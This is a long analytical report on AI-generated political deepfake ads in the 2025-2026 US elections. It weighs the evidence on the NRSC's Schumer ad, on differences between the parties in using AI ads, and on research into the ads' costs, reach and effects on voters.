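Some reporting supports Collins's other defence, that his team was acting "just like the White House". Axios wrote that the White House's digital operation "sets the tone" for the party's aggressive use of AI, and Reuters wrote that Republicans were "following the lead" of Trump's White House.

The dates are consistent with the NRSC following Trump's example. Trump was sharing AI images within days of taking office in January 2025, about eight months before the NRSC's first known AI ad. He later posted a deepfake of Chuck Schumer over the government shutdown, and the NRSC released its own less than three weeks after that.

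But neither article quotes anyone from the NRSC saying that the committee copied the White House. Joanna Rodriguez defended the ads with her "own words" argument and, in Semafor, by saying that AI saves time and donors' money. She didn't mention Trump's videos in either defence.

Collins is the best witness for the claim because he made it himself, but he also had a motive, since a Republican in a contested primary loses nothing by comparing himself to a Republican president. His campaign also told AccessWDUN that both the NRSC and the White House had made AI videos, so by its own account it had two models. His ad looks more like the NRSC's, because both show a realistic senator talking to the camera about the shutdown, with a small disclaimer, and only the invented words are closer to Trump's.

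Earlier AI political ads are evidence against the White House as the source of the technique. The NRSC could have got the idea from Never Back Down's 2023 ad, which used an AI-generated Trump voice. The committee's labels are also evidence against simple copying, since it can't have learned to label AI content from posts that had no labels.

Weigel wrote in Semafor that Trump had often amplified AI images "in a political vacuum", through replies on X and reposts on Truth Social, whereas the NRSC had used AI in ways that deeply angered Democrats. Unlike a stranger's cartoon reposted by a president, an NRSC ad has a script, a target in a contested state and a press release.

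This describes the jet video well but the sombrero video poorly. Trump posted the sombrero video hours after negotiating with the two men in it. It clearly angered Democrats, and it had 23 million views by the time Straight Arrow News published *Trump posts AI video falsely showing Schumer, Jeffries denigrating Democrats*. The photograph of Levy Armstrong doesn't fit either, because an official account posted it within hours of her arrest, with a caption written for the occasion. In any case, Weigel's distinction concerns how the two operations work, and a committee that plans its ads carefully can still have got the idea, or the confidence to use it, from someone who doesn't plan.

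The White House's example more plausibly made the NRSC bolder. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, told Huamani that when the White House shares AI content it "grants permission" to other powerful people to share unlabelled fakes. If a president can share a fake video of Schumer saying obscenities and a Republican senator calls it hilarious, the NRSC risks little with its own side by faking footage of Schumer saying six words he really said. That permission had limits. Collins still faced objections from Dooley and the radio host, and both he and the NRSC labelled their fakes.

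The similarity between the videos can't establish even that much. The shutdown gave every Republican the same subject and made Schumer the natural target. The tools had become cheap and good enough for everyone at about the same time, so the White House and the NRSC could have each had the idea of faking Schumer independently. An account from inside the NRSC of who proposed its Schumer ad, and whether that was before or after 29 September, would be much better evidence than the resemblance.

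## Politico's observation that the parties use deepfakes unequally

In October 2025, after the Schumer ad, Politico's Adam Wren wrote that other examples of AI-generated advertising "have also come from Republicans". Wren cited the Braun ad in Indiana, the fake videos on Donald Trump's account, and two NRSC ads (the one against Janet Mills and the simulated group chat). Prager quoted the passage in the March 2026 Common Dreams article on the Talarico deepfake, introducing it by saying that the parties were not deploying deepfakes "equally".

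"Equally" is Prager's word, not Wren's. The quoted passage doesn't use "deepfakes" either, and not all of its examples are clearly deepfakes. Wren broke the story of the Braun ad in 2024, and WFYI (2024) reported that the ad drew complaints for changing the text on signs voters were holding.

The passage also gives examples rather than a count. It leaves out an ad against Roy Cooper that the NRSC released in September 2025 and made entirely with AI, according to an early October report by NOTUS. The passage mentions only Republicans, although Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, had posted AI videos by then.

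Eleven days before the Schumer ad, Schneier and Nathan Sanders predicted in *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier, 2025) that one party, probably the Republicans, would be the main user of AI in the 2026 campaign.

"Unequal" could mean that Republicans run more AI ads, that they make more realistic fakes of named opponents, that both their party committees and their individual candidates make them, or that Republican campaigns use AI more in all their work. These claims need different evidence, and the last is by far the weakest.

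### The number of ads

In March 2026, Reuters reported that Republicans "appear to be" using the technology more often than Democrats, citing politics experts and its own review of publicly available ads. Reuters didn't say how many ads it reviewed or how it chose them, so the review is about as reliable as an informed impression. Axios similarly wrote in April that Democrats, "with few exceptions", had not been using AI in ads.

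The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, has published counts. The table combines those in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) with those in a later update, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

| | 28 May 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI ads identified | 33 | 164 |
| From Republican or conservative sponsors | 70% | 80% |
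| From Democratic or liberal sponsors | 18% | 11% |
| With an AI disclaimer | 48% | 31% |

That is about four Republican ads for every Democratic one in May, and about seven in September. The New York Times put the Republican share above 80% in October, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put it at 90%. These counts may not be independent, since they may draw on the same tracking data, but all are far from parity.

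None of them gives the share of each party's advertising that used AI, either. A party that ran more ads overall would presumably run more AI ads too, but this would explain the September figures only if Republicans had run about seven times as many ads as Democrats, which is hard to believe.

The Wesleyan count covers ads on television, streaming services and digital platforms, with an estimate of the spending on each. It probably misses videos that a politician or committee posts for free, as the NRSC said it did with the Schumer ad. That would leave out most of both Newsom's and Trump's output.

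Wren based the generalisation on a handful of ads, and it turned out to be right. The project began publishing its count seven months after Wren's article.

### Realistic fakes of named opponents

A count of AI ads gives a synthetic crowd the same weight as a fake confession. The Wesleyan reports don't break down deepfakes of opponents by party, so the evidence here is limited to individual cases.

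Republicans have released plenty of deepfakes besides the NRSC's ads and Mike Collins's fake Ossoff. In February 2026 the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, released three AI ads against Abigail Spanberger, the state's Democratic governor. One of them, Reuters reported, alternates real footage of her response to Trump's State of the Union address with AI footage in which she promises "commie socialist Marxism" and "free stuff for illegals". The words are too silly to fool many people, though the real footage makes the ad more convincing, as it did in the Schumer ad. By September Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee in Texas, had also released a realistic ad in which an AI Talarico makes controversial statements, according to Axios.

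Newsom is the most prominent Democratic counterexample. Reuters described him as frequently using deepfake videos to "troll" Trump. His posts have shown Trump as Marie Antoinette and a JD Vance whom CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) called "cartoonishly oafish". CJR also accused Newsom of contradicting the spirit of a law he signed in 2024 against deceptive altered content in elections. He does look inconsistent, but nobody would take the Marie Antoinette post as real, so his posts are closer to cartoons than to the NRSC's deepfake of Schumer.

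Jasmine Crockett's February 2026 ad in the Texas Senate primary is a more awkward case for Democrats. It ends with an image of the candidate surrounded by supporters. Google's Gemini chatbot identified the image as made by Google's AI, and The Texas Tribune noticed blurred faces and bodies but could not be completely certain that the image was AI-generated. When people complained, her campaign praised the ad's "hundreds of hours of real craft" and its union labour, without saying whether it had used AI. The image attacked nobody, but it could give viewers a false idea of how much support Crockett had.

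Crockett also posted a video of herself and Trump as babies, made by a parody channel. That one is plainly a cartoon.

Andrew Cuomo, the former Democratic governor of New York, used a deepfake of himself in an October 2025 ad for his mayoral campaign, appearing as a subway driver, a stock trader and a window cleaner. His spokesman, Rich Azzopardi, told NOTUS that the campaign had wanted an "uncanny valley of cartoonishness" to stand out among other commercials. Cuomo was running as an independent, so the ad is weak evidence of how Democrats use deepfakes.

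A later ad from Harry Dunn, a Democratic House candidate in Maryland, briefly shows AI-generated men in suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC" (the pro-Israel lobby group) throwing golden basketballs at a carnival stall. The men are synthetic performers, like the NRSC's sportscasters.

The closest Democratic match for the NRSC's invented scenes is the image of Representative Julie Johnson with Trump and Kristi Noem. According to Weigel, it came from The New Leadership PAC, a group supporting her primary opponent, Colin Allred, whose campaign distanced itself from it. But the image targeted another Democrat and didn't attribute any words to her. None of these reports describes a Democratic ad in which a realistic fake of a Republican confesses something to the camera.

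### Republicans against Republicans

Republicans also used deepfakes against each other. In the Texas Senate primary, Paxton ran an ad that showed John Cornyn dancing with Crockett and ended with small print describing some of the content as "satire that does not represent real events". Cornyn's campaign replied with an AI-generated Paxton driving a convertible with two women labelled "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2", a reference to allegations of infidelity. Cornyn had also used the fake clips of Hunt.

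Less prominent candidates copied the method. Kat Wall, a Republican running for the Texas House, released a video against the incumbent, Angelia Orr, that used a clone of Orr's voice and deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. The narrator says at the end that the video is a parody. Axios reported that an ad in Kentucky showed Representative Thomas Massie checking into a hotel and holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Massie's supporters responded with an AI version of his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Trump in a foxhole.

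These ads complicate the figures because Wesleyan sorts ads by sponsor. A Republican share of 80% therefore doesn't mean 80% of AI ads attacked Democrats. Expensive Republican primaries in Texas, Georgia and Kentucky may also have pushed up the May count. But they can't be the main explanation for the Republican share, because it was higher in September, when most of the primaries were over.

### Party committees

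Reuters wrote in March 2026 that the Democrats' national campaign committees "have not yet sought to mirror the NRSC's efforts". By mid-April the NRSC had made more than half a dozen AI spots against Democrats, according to Axios. In October 2025, NOTUS had asked the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, the NRSC's counterpart, whether it would use AI in its advertising, and the committee did not answer.

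This is the clearest difference between the parties, and a count of candidates understates its importance. Newsom's posts reflect the taste of one governor who may run for president, but the NRSC works for Republicans across the country. Candidates who see it use a deepfake can assume that the party's professionals approve.

However, the comparison rests on very few organisations, and on the Republican side mostly on the NRSC itself. A single decision by the Democratic committee to use deepfakes could have ended the disparity. In late October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) still described Democrats as largely avoiding fabricated attack videos, though it was referring to the party in general, not its committees.

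### AI in everyday campaign work

The figure most often used to show a general gap in AI use between the parties comes from the American Association of Political Consultants' *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), in which 64% of Republican consultants said they used AI at work every day, compared with 49% of Democrats.

The survey had 213 respondents, about 96 from each party, so the margin of error on the 15-point gap is roughly 14 points. The result would be weak evidence on its own, but the association's 2025 survey found almost the same gap, 44% against 28%, which makes a real difference more likely. The 2025 figures also show that Democrats were more active in 2026 than Republicans had been a year earlier. A lag of about a year is a much smaller difference than a seven-to-one gap in ads.

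A smaller survey suggests that the parties differ mainly in what they use AI for. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reported that 61% of Republican campaign professionals used it to generate images, video or audio, against 25% of Democrats. More Democrats than Republicans used it for research (68% against 58%), and Democrats were three times as likely to have a formal AI policy. Only 68 people took part, split roughly equally between the parties according to Campaigns and Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*. With so few people, the exact percentages don't mean much, but the 36-point gap in generating images, video or audio is large enough to take seriously.

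Democrats have AI tools too. *AI and the Future of American Politics*, by Schneier and Sanders, compared investors in campaign technology. Higher Ground Labs, a progressive fund with a significant focus on AI, said it had invested $50 million since 2017, while the Republican-aligned Startup Caucus had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini for coding and data analysis, and an official told Axios that staff use had risen. Republican strategists have been polling simulated voters with a product called Aaru.

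Democrats also aren't more reluctant than Republicans to use AI in ordinary jobs. *The Politics of AI*, a study of American workers, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used it frequently in early 2026. Differences in education accounted for most of that gap. A general dislike of AI among Democratic voters therefore isn't what keeps Democratic campaigns from making AI ads.

### Whether Republican ads are easier to count

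Susan Collins, the Republican senator from Maine, told NOTUS in October 2025 that AI in campaigns was "widespread on both sides of the aisle". She gave no examples, but she could still be right if Democrats use AI in ways that nobody notices, and there are reasons to suspect that some do.

The NRSC usually discloses its use of AI, and "No Thanks, Janet" is known as an AI ad only because the committee said so. If a Democratic group generated five voters for a similar ad and didn't disclose it, the ad might never be counted. The group would also have a motive for not disclosing it, since Weigel found Democrats unwilling to talk about the subject. Crockett's campaign wouldn't discuss its crowd even when the Tribune asked.

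News coverage could add to the bias. Wesleyan's May count relied mostly on press reports and disclaimers, so it was more likely to include ads that caused outrage or carried a label.

But the Republican share rose as the method improved. If labels and coverage had created the gap, it should have narrowed. By September the project's own staff were also flagging and confirming suspected AI ads. The share of identified ads with a disclaimer fell from 48% to 31%, so most of the newly identified ads had no label.

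That test is imperfect because coders also find some kinds of AI more easily than others. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in May that they caught "the obvious deepfakes" but missed less obvious uses. The gap across all AI ads may therefore be smaller than seven to one, particularly if Democrats mostly use AI for backgrounds and voiceovers.

Undercounting is a much less convincing explanation for the gap in deepfakes of opponents. A Republican senator who appeared in a realistic Democratic fake would have good reason to complain, and reporters who had spent months covering Republican deepfakes would have been eager to report it.

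### Why Republicans do it more

Republicans tend to attribute the difference to their appetite for risk. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told Weigel that they were willing to "push the envelope" and said, "There's no prize for running an artisanal campaign." Wilson is an AI enthusiast who helped run the 68-person survey, so he is partly promoting the technology.

Differing ethical views can't be the main explanation either, at least among consultants. The AAPC survey included a question about using AI to make realistic audio of a candidate reading a quotation from a printed article, which is almost exactly what the NRSC did to Schumer. With disclosure, 48% of Republican consultants and 45% of Democratic ones called this ethical, while 36% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats called it unethical. Consultants disagreed far more within each party than between the parties. Without disclosure,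 large majorities in both parties objected.

Supporters' reactions seem more important. Weigel reported that low-quality AI content, often called "slop", causes a backlash among progressives but not among conservatives. Cuomo's experience fits this. His main opponent, Zohran Mamdani, criticised him for replacing filmmakers and asked whether a fake Cuomo might be better than the real one.

Some evidence points the other way. Schneier and Sanders cited a June 2025 Pew poll in which Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about the growing use of AI. In Anchor Change's survey, 61% of Democratic professionals and 52% of Republican ones worried about a backlash from voters, a difference of about three people. Both findings are compatible with Weigel's if the objections come less from ordinary voters than from the activists and artists around Democratic campaigns.

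Many of those objections are about jobs. Weigel described Democrats' dread of what AI will do to visual artists and camera crews, and Axios found Democratic operatives worried about their own work. Crockett's campaign evidently thought "union labor" was a good answer to a complaint about AI. A Democrat who has warned about layoffs or data centres would also look hypocritical using AI in an ad. In the AAPC survey, however, only about 15% of consultants across both parties put job losses among their top three concerns, while more than 60% chose deceptive deepfakes.

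Trump's example may have emboldened Republicans, but it also influenced a Democrat, Newsom, whose videos parody Trump's posts. Schneier and Sanders thought the parties' positions on AI owed more to political dynamics than to ideology, with Democrats, out of power, largely reacting to Republicans. If so, the gap could close quickly once Democrats decide that AI ads work.

The most plausible explanation is that a Democratic campaign that uses deepfakes faces more backlash from its own side than a Republican one does. Democratic consultants have the tools, and nearly half of them accept a labelled recreation of a quotation, so the parties differ little in ability or principle. However, the evidence for this backlash is mostly what strategists tell reporters, and their explanations of the other party's behaviour are more reliable than their estimates of it.

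### Whether Democrats should respond in kind

Democratic senators disagreed within a week of the Schumer ad about whether their party should use AI the same way. "If they fuck around, we got to fuck around too," Ruben Gallego of Arizona told NOTUS, adding that Democrats should "absolutely" use AI if their opponents did. Andy Kim of New Jersey feared that AI attack ads would take politics "down a dark path" and wanted the party to say from the outset that such ads were wrong. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts said AI "should not be used to put words in anyone's mouth."

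Gallego argues that a party puts itself at an unfair disadvantage if it gives up an effective tactic that its opponents use. This depends on deepfakes being effective, which was only a guess in October 2025. Their use by both parties would also not help viewers, who would then have to recognize fakes from each.

Warren's rule forbids the synthetic Schumer and Talarico, but a Democrat could follow it and still run Dunn's ad with the basketballs. Julian Mulvey, a Democratic ad maker, took roughly this position in comments to Weigel. He approved of rules against putting words into opponents' mouths but thought that AI offered "too many visual storytelling opportunities to not embrace". Invented scenes are difficult for this compromise because they can contain no words, as with the picture of Johnson with Trump and Noem.

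Republicans weren't united either. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said he hoped AI was not becoming fair game, though he was fine with obvious fakes meant to be funny. Josh Hawley of Missouri, who co-sponsored a bill against deceptive AI ads, called the Schumer video "kind of on the border".

By June 2026, Democratic candidates targeted by AI attack ads had a more immediate problem. Egan and Stein (2026) wrote in *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* that answering such an ad draws more attention to it, while ignoring it risks letting voters believe it. Candidates would still face this choice if they made deepfakes of their opponents.

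## What is known about reach, cost and effect on voters

When reporters asked about the ads, the NRSC cited their view counts and low cost, neither of which shows whether the ads changed anyone's mind. Ruben Gallego went further when he argued for copying the Republicans, assuming that deepfakes work. Many people who want to restrict deepfakes make the same assumption.

### Views

Earlier NRSC AI ads had drawn a few thousand views each, but the Schumer ad had almost 500,000 on X by the afternoon of the day it appeared, according to NOTUS. The following week, Joanna Rodriguez of the NRSC told NOTUS that the ad had 1.7 million views, and compared that with the "100,000+" subscribers who could have read the quotation in Punchbowl. By 5 November, more than 1.8 million people had watched the ad on X alone, according to Dean Karayanis in The Washington Times.

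If these figures all count the same thing, the ad gained more than a million views in its first week and only about 100,000 over the next two. That would fit a burst of news interest. But Rodriguez didn't say which platforms her total covered, or whether it counted plays of the video or appearances of the post in people's feeds.

Karayanis was wrong to count views as people. Somebody who watches a clip three times can add three views, and a video that autoplays as a user scrolls past may add one too. View counts also don't show why people watched. Journalists shared the Schumer ad because it alarmed them, and news outlets wrote about it as a deepfake. Readers who then watched it raised the number that the NRSC cited as proof of success. The count on the original post also excludes people who saw the clip in a television report or a copied upload.

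The target of an attack can get more attention than the attacker. When Senate Republicans circulated a genuine clip of James Talarico comparing Christ to a deported immigrant, he reposted it with the words "I approve this message". His post outperformed theirs sixfold, according to The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops*.

The few thousand views for the earlier ads are probably a better guide to the NRSC's usual audience, since the Schumer ad had a famous target and some novelty. Even so, the Schumer ad had far fewer views than the 23 million that Straight Arrow News reported for Donald Trump's fake video of Schumer. None of these counts separates voters in Maine or Georgia from other viewers, which would matter most to a committee trying to win Senate seats.

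### Cost

Rodriguez told NOTUS that the Schumer video had achieved its reach "for $0". That is believable for advertising time, since posting on X is free, but it can't be the whole cost of the ad, because somebody on a salary presumably wrote the script, ran the software and edited in the news footage. In April 2026 she told Weigel, more cautiously, that AI could save "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work". Other Republicans told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials.

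AI could plausibly make political ads cheaper to produce, but the saving isn't automatic. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, tested AI voices for political ads and described the results in Campaigns and Elections' *A Test Run for AI Voiceover*. He thought that, at an hourly rate, the AI voice would probably have cost more than a human voice artist, at least the first time.

Spending records could settle only part of this. Federal committees report whom they paid, how much and for what broad purpose, so the NRSC's filings might list a payment to an AI company or a production firm. But Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that campaigns may report AI software together with other technical tools, and a campaign using a free tool has nothing to report. The filings also don't record how many hours an employee saved or what the same ad would have cost with a camera crew. To check Rodriguez's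 claim, an auditor would need the committee's internal budgets for comparable ads made with AI and with a camera crew.

The large sums in news reports about AI ads are the cost of placing the ads, not making them. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports what sponsors paid to place the project's 164 ads, an average of roughly $490,000 per ad, though the amounts varied widely. Deck later put the total for the midterms at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies a 2024 total of around $62,000 at most, which is so low that it may partly reflect how few people were looking for AI ads then.

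Saving a few thousand dollars on production hardly matters when placement costs half a million. It matters a great deal for a video that nobody pays to place, such as the Schumer ad, because production is then nearly the entire cost. Cheap production also lets a committee make many videos and wait for one to spread. By that October, the NRSC had released several ads that hardly anyone watched and one that spread widely, which looks like that approach, whether or not the committee planned it.

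### The NBC News poll

In his Bulwark article, Max Flugrath used a poll to argue that the Schumer ad had failed. He is a Democratic strategist and wrote the article to advise Democrats on beating AI attack ads, so he had a reason to want that conclusion.

NBC News' *Republicans shoulder more shutdown blame* reported a sound poll of 1,000 registered voters. The interviews ran from 24 to 28 October 2025, starting a week after the NRSC posted the ad. 52% of voters blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for the shutdown, and 42% blamed congressional Democrats. The margin of error was 3.1 points.

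The poll numbers don't support Flugrath's conclusion about the ad, because nobody knows what they would have been without it. The story doesn't mention any attempt to ask voters whether they had seen the ad, or to compare those who had with those who hadn't. An NRSC official could make an equally bad argument for the opposite conclusion by crediting the deepfake with some of the 42% who blamed Democrats, the highest share in 30 years of NBC polling on shutdowns.

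Comparing the result with earlier polls doesn't help much, because the pollsters asked different questions:

- Before the shutdown began, Montanaro (2025), in *Republicans get more of the blame than Democrats for a potential shutdown*, reported that 38% would blame Republicans, 27% Democrats and 31% both.
- In a poll published just before the ad, AP-NORC's *Most see the federal shutdown as a problem*, people rated each side separately. Trump and the Republicans bore substantial responsibility according to 58%, and congressional Democrats according to 54%.
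- Five days after the ad, Quinnipiac University's *Who Is More Responsible for the Government Shutdown?* (2025) had 45% blaming congressional Republicans and 39% congressional Democrats.

The Republican disadvantage shrinks from 11 points to 4, then grows to 6 and then 10, but much of that movement could come from the wording.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, tracked each week whom Americans blamed for the shutdown. On 22 October, *Government Shutdown Week 3* (Seifert, Russell and colleagues, 2025) reported no shift in blame over the previous two weeks. A week later, *Government Shutdown Week 4* (Russell, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans blamed Trump and Republicans by a 14-point margin, up from 10. So opinion moved away from the NRSC's message, if it moved at all. This doesn't mean the ad backfired, because food assistance for millions of people was about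 to run out in those same days, which is a much more obvious reason for voters to get angry with the party in power.

The ad's audience was also far too small for a national poll to detect an effect. The United States has roughly 170 million registered voters. If all 1.7 million views had come from different registered voters, and one in ten of them had switched from blaming Republicans to blaming Democrats, each party's share would have moved by a tenth of a percentage point. That would be a very large effect for a 30-second video.

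### The study that Reuters cited

In March 2026 Reuters wrote that, according to strategists and experts, deepfake ads "appear to be effective". The only research it cited for this was a 2025 paper in the Journal of Creative Communications. According to Reuters, the paper found that people struggle to identify deepfakes and that the videos affect their opinions.

Momeni (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Deepfakes*, analysed the comments under one Instagram deepfake of Hillary Clinton. Comments are useful for learning how people talk about a fake, and some commenters evidently took the video seriously. But people who comment are an unusual minority of viewers, and their comments don't show what they thought of Clinton beforehand. Somebody who writes that the video proves she is corrupt may already have believed it. The study was not an experiment, and it doesn't support a claim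 that campaign deepfakes change votes.

### Experiments on political deepfakes

Better evidence comes from an experiment led by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and summarised in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026). In 2021 the team surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Some saw a genuine political address. Others saw a manipulated one, in which the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, or the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma seemed to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

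Participants found the fakes much less believable than the real videos, but still thought worse of the politician after watching them. The drop was largest among people who had already liked the politician. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the footage but did not restore their opinion of the politician. Among Americans, seeing the fake a second time lowered that opinion further without making the fake more believable. Most of the negative effect on opinion had faded by the end of the week.

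This suggests that a deepfake can do harm even when viewers recognise it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, similarly told Axios that negative feelings about a public figure can persist even when voters know an ad is synthetic. But the fading of the effect matters at least as much for the NRSC, because if it wears off within days, one viewing of the Talarico ad in March would not affect votes in November.

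The experiment also only loosely resembles the NRSC's ads. Hameleers's team compared outrageous words with ordinary ones, so part of the damage may have come from the words rather than the fake face. Pelosi's lines were invented and contradicted what viewers knew about her, whereas Talarico's posts were real. The 2021 videos also had visible glitches and used voice actors. A more believable fake might do more harm, or longer-lasting harm, but the experiment didn't test one.

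A newer study with better fakes is *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Utah Valley University asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure about housing assistance, then asked again after each person had watched one of four videos, either real or AI-generated and either for or against the measure. Only 16.4% of those who saw a deepfake identified it as one, while 58.7% thought it was real. The researchers found no significant difference in how much the real and synthetic videos changed opinions, and concluded that deepfakes influence voters as effectively as real media.

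The result on detection is worrying, given how faint the NRSC's labels are. The conclusion about influence is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers measured how much each person changed but not in which direction, so they counted someone the video annoyed into voting the other way the same as someone it persuaded. They also had no group that watched nothing. People often give slightly different answers when a survey repeats a question, and without such a group, nobody can separate that variation from persuasion. The two kinds of video may have been equally persuasive, or neither may have had any effect.

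### The same message in video and in text

The research most closely related to recreated quotations compares the same message in different formats, so it is relevant to Hany Farid's suggestion that the NRSC could have used a captioned photograph.

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made new deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, and found that people considered them about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. PsyPost described another study in which homemade political deepfakes could fool voters but may not have done so better than plain text. In a follow-up, between 86% and 92% of participants correctly identified the fake story.

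These results count against Karayanis's view that the deepfake was more persuasive than a traditional reading of the quotation, and they make some of the alarm about deepfakes look exaggerated. Sarah Kreps of Cornell went further when Ken Paxton released his own AI version of Talarico in September 2026, telling Axios that Paxton would probably have been better off "just letting the quotes speak for themselves".

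Still, both studies tested false stories and mainly measured whether people believed them. Schumer's words were real, so the open question is whether the deepfake's grin makes people dislike him more than a caption with the same words would. People could find the two equally believable even if the deepfake did more damage.

Testing is a better guide than intuition here. In Huynh's trial of AI voices, a female voice impressed him most because it sounded the most human and emotional, but he said it was "a complete dud" with the audience.

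### The November 2026 results

Democrats won the Senate races in all five states that the known NRSC AI ads had targeted, taking Texas, Maine and North Carolina from the Republicans and holding Georgia and Michigan, according to CBS News' *2026 Senate midterm election results as Democrats win control* (2026). In Texas, Talarico beat Paxton. In Georgia, Jon Ossoff led Mike Collins, who had used a deepfake of him, by 59% to 41% in a nearly complete count from ABC News' *Maine Democrat Troy Jackson projected to win Senate race* (2026).

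These results don't show whether the ads worked, because Democrats also won in Kansas, South Carolina and Mississippi, which none of those ads had targeted. Roll Call's *Key midterm election results* (2026) recorded that Democrats had flipped eight Senate seats and 44 House seats by 12 November. With a national swing that large, the NRSC's candidates could have lost even if every ad had helped them a little. In Maine, the committee had attacked Janet Mills and Graham Platner, but the nominee who beat Susan Collins was someone else.

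### An experiment that would measure the effect

A researcher could test the Schumer or Talarico ad directly by recruiting voters who hadn't seen it and assigning them at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What its members watch |
|---|---|
| 1 | An unrelated video |
| 2 | The ad with the quotation as text over a photograph |
| 3 | The ad with the same words from an AI copy of the politician whose face and tone stay neutral |
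| 4 | The ad as the NRSC released it |

The narration, news footage and label would otherwise be identical. Comparing groups 1 and 4 would show the effect of the whole ad. Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show the effect of a moving, talking likeness, and comparing groups 3 and 4 would show the effect of the expression and delivery the NRSC chose. The Talarico version would need another group that heard the posts without the invented remarks.

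Participants would say how they planned to vote and whether they believed the politician had said the words on camera. They would also rate the politician and the ad's sponsor, since a deepfake that hurts its target may also hurt its maker. The researcher would repeat the questions a week later and again near the election, because Hameleers's team found that the effects faded.

The sample would have to be large. Detecting a two-point difference between two groups takes about 9,800 people in each, assuming voters split about evenly and the study uses the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). A five-point difference takes about 1,600 in each, but few ads shift the vote that much.

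Surveys also can't show how an ad affects people who might scroll past it on X, because participants watch what the researcher gives them. A field trial could. The NRSC could pay to show an ad to a random half of the voters on a list, withhold it from the rest, and have pollsters interview both halves without mentioning the ad. The committee is better placed than any university to do this. Republican strategists can also test ads on Aaru's simulated voters, according to Axios, but someone would still have to check the predictions against real voters.
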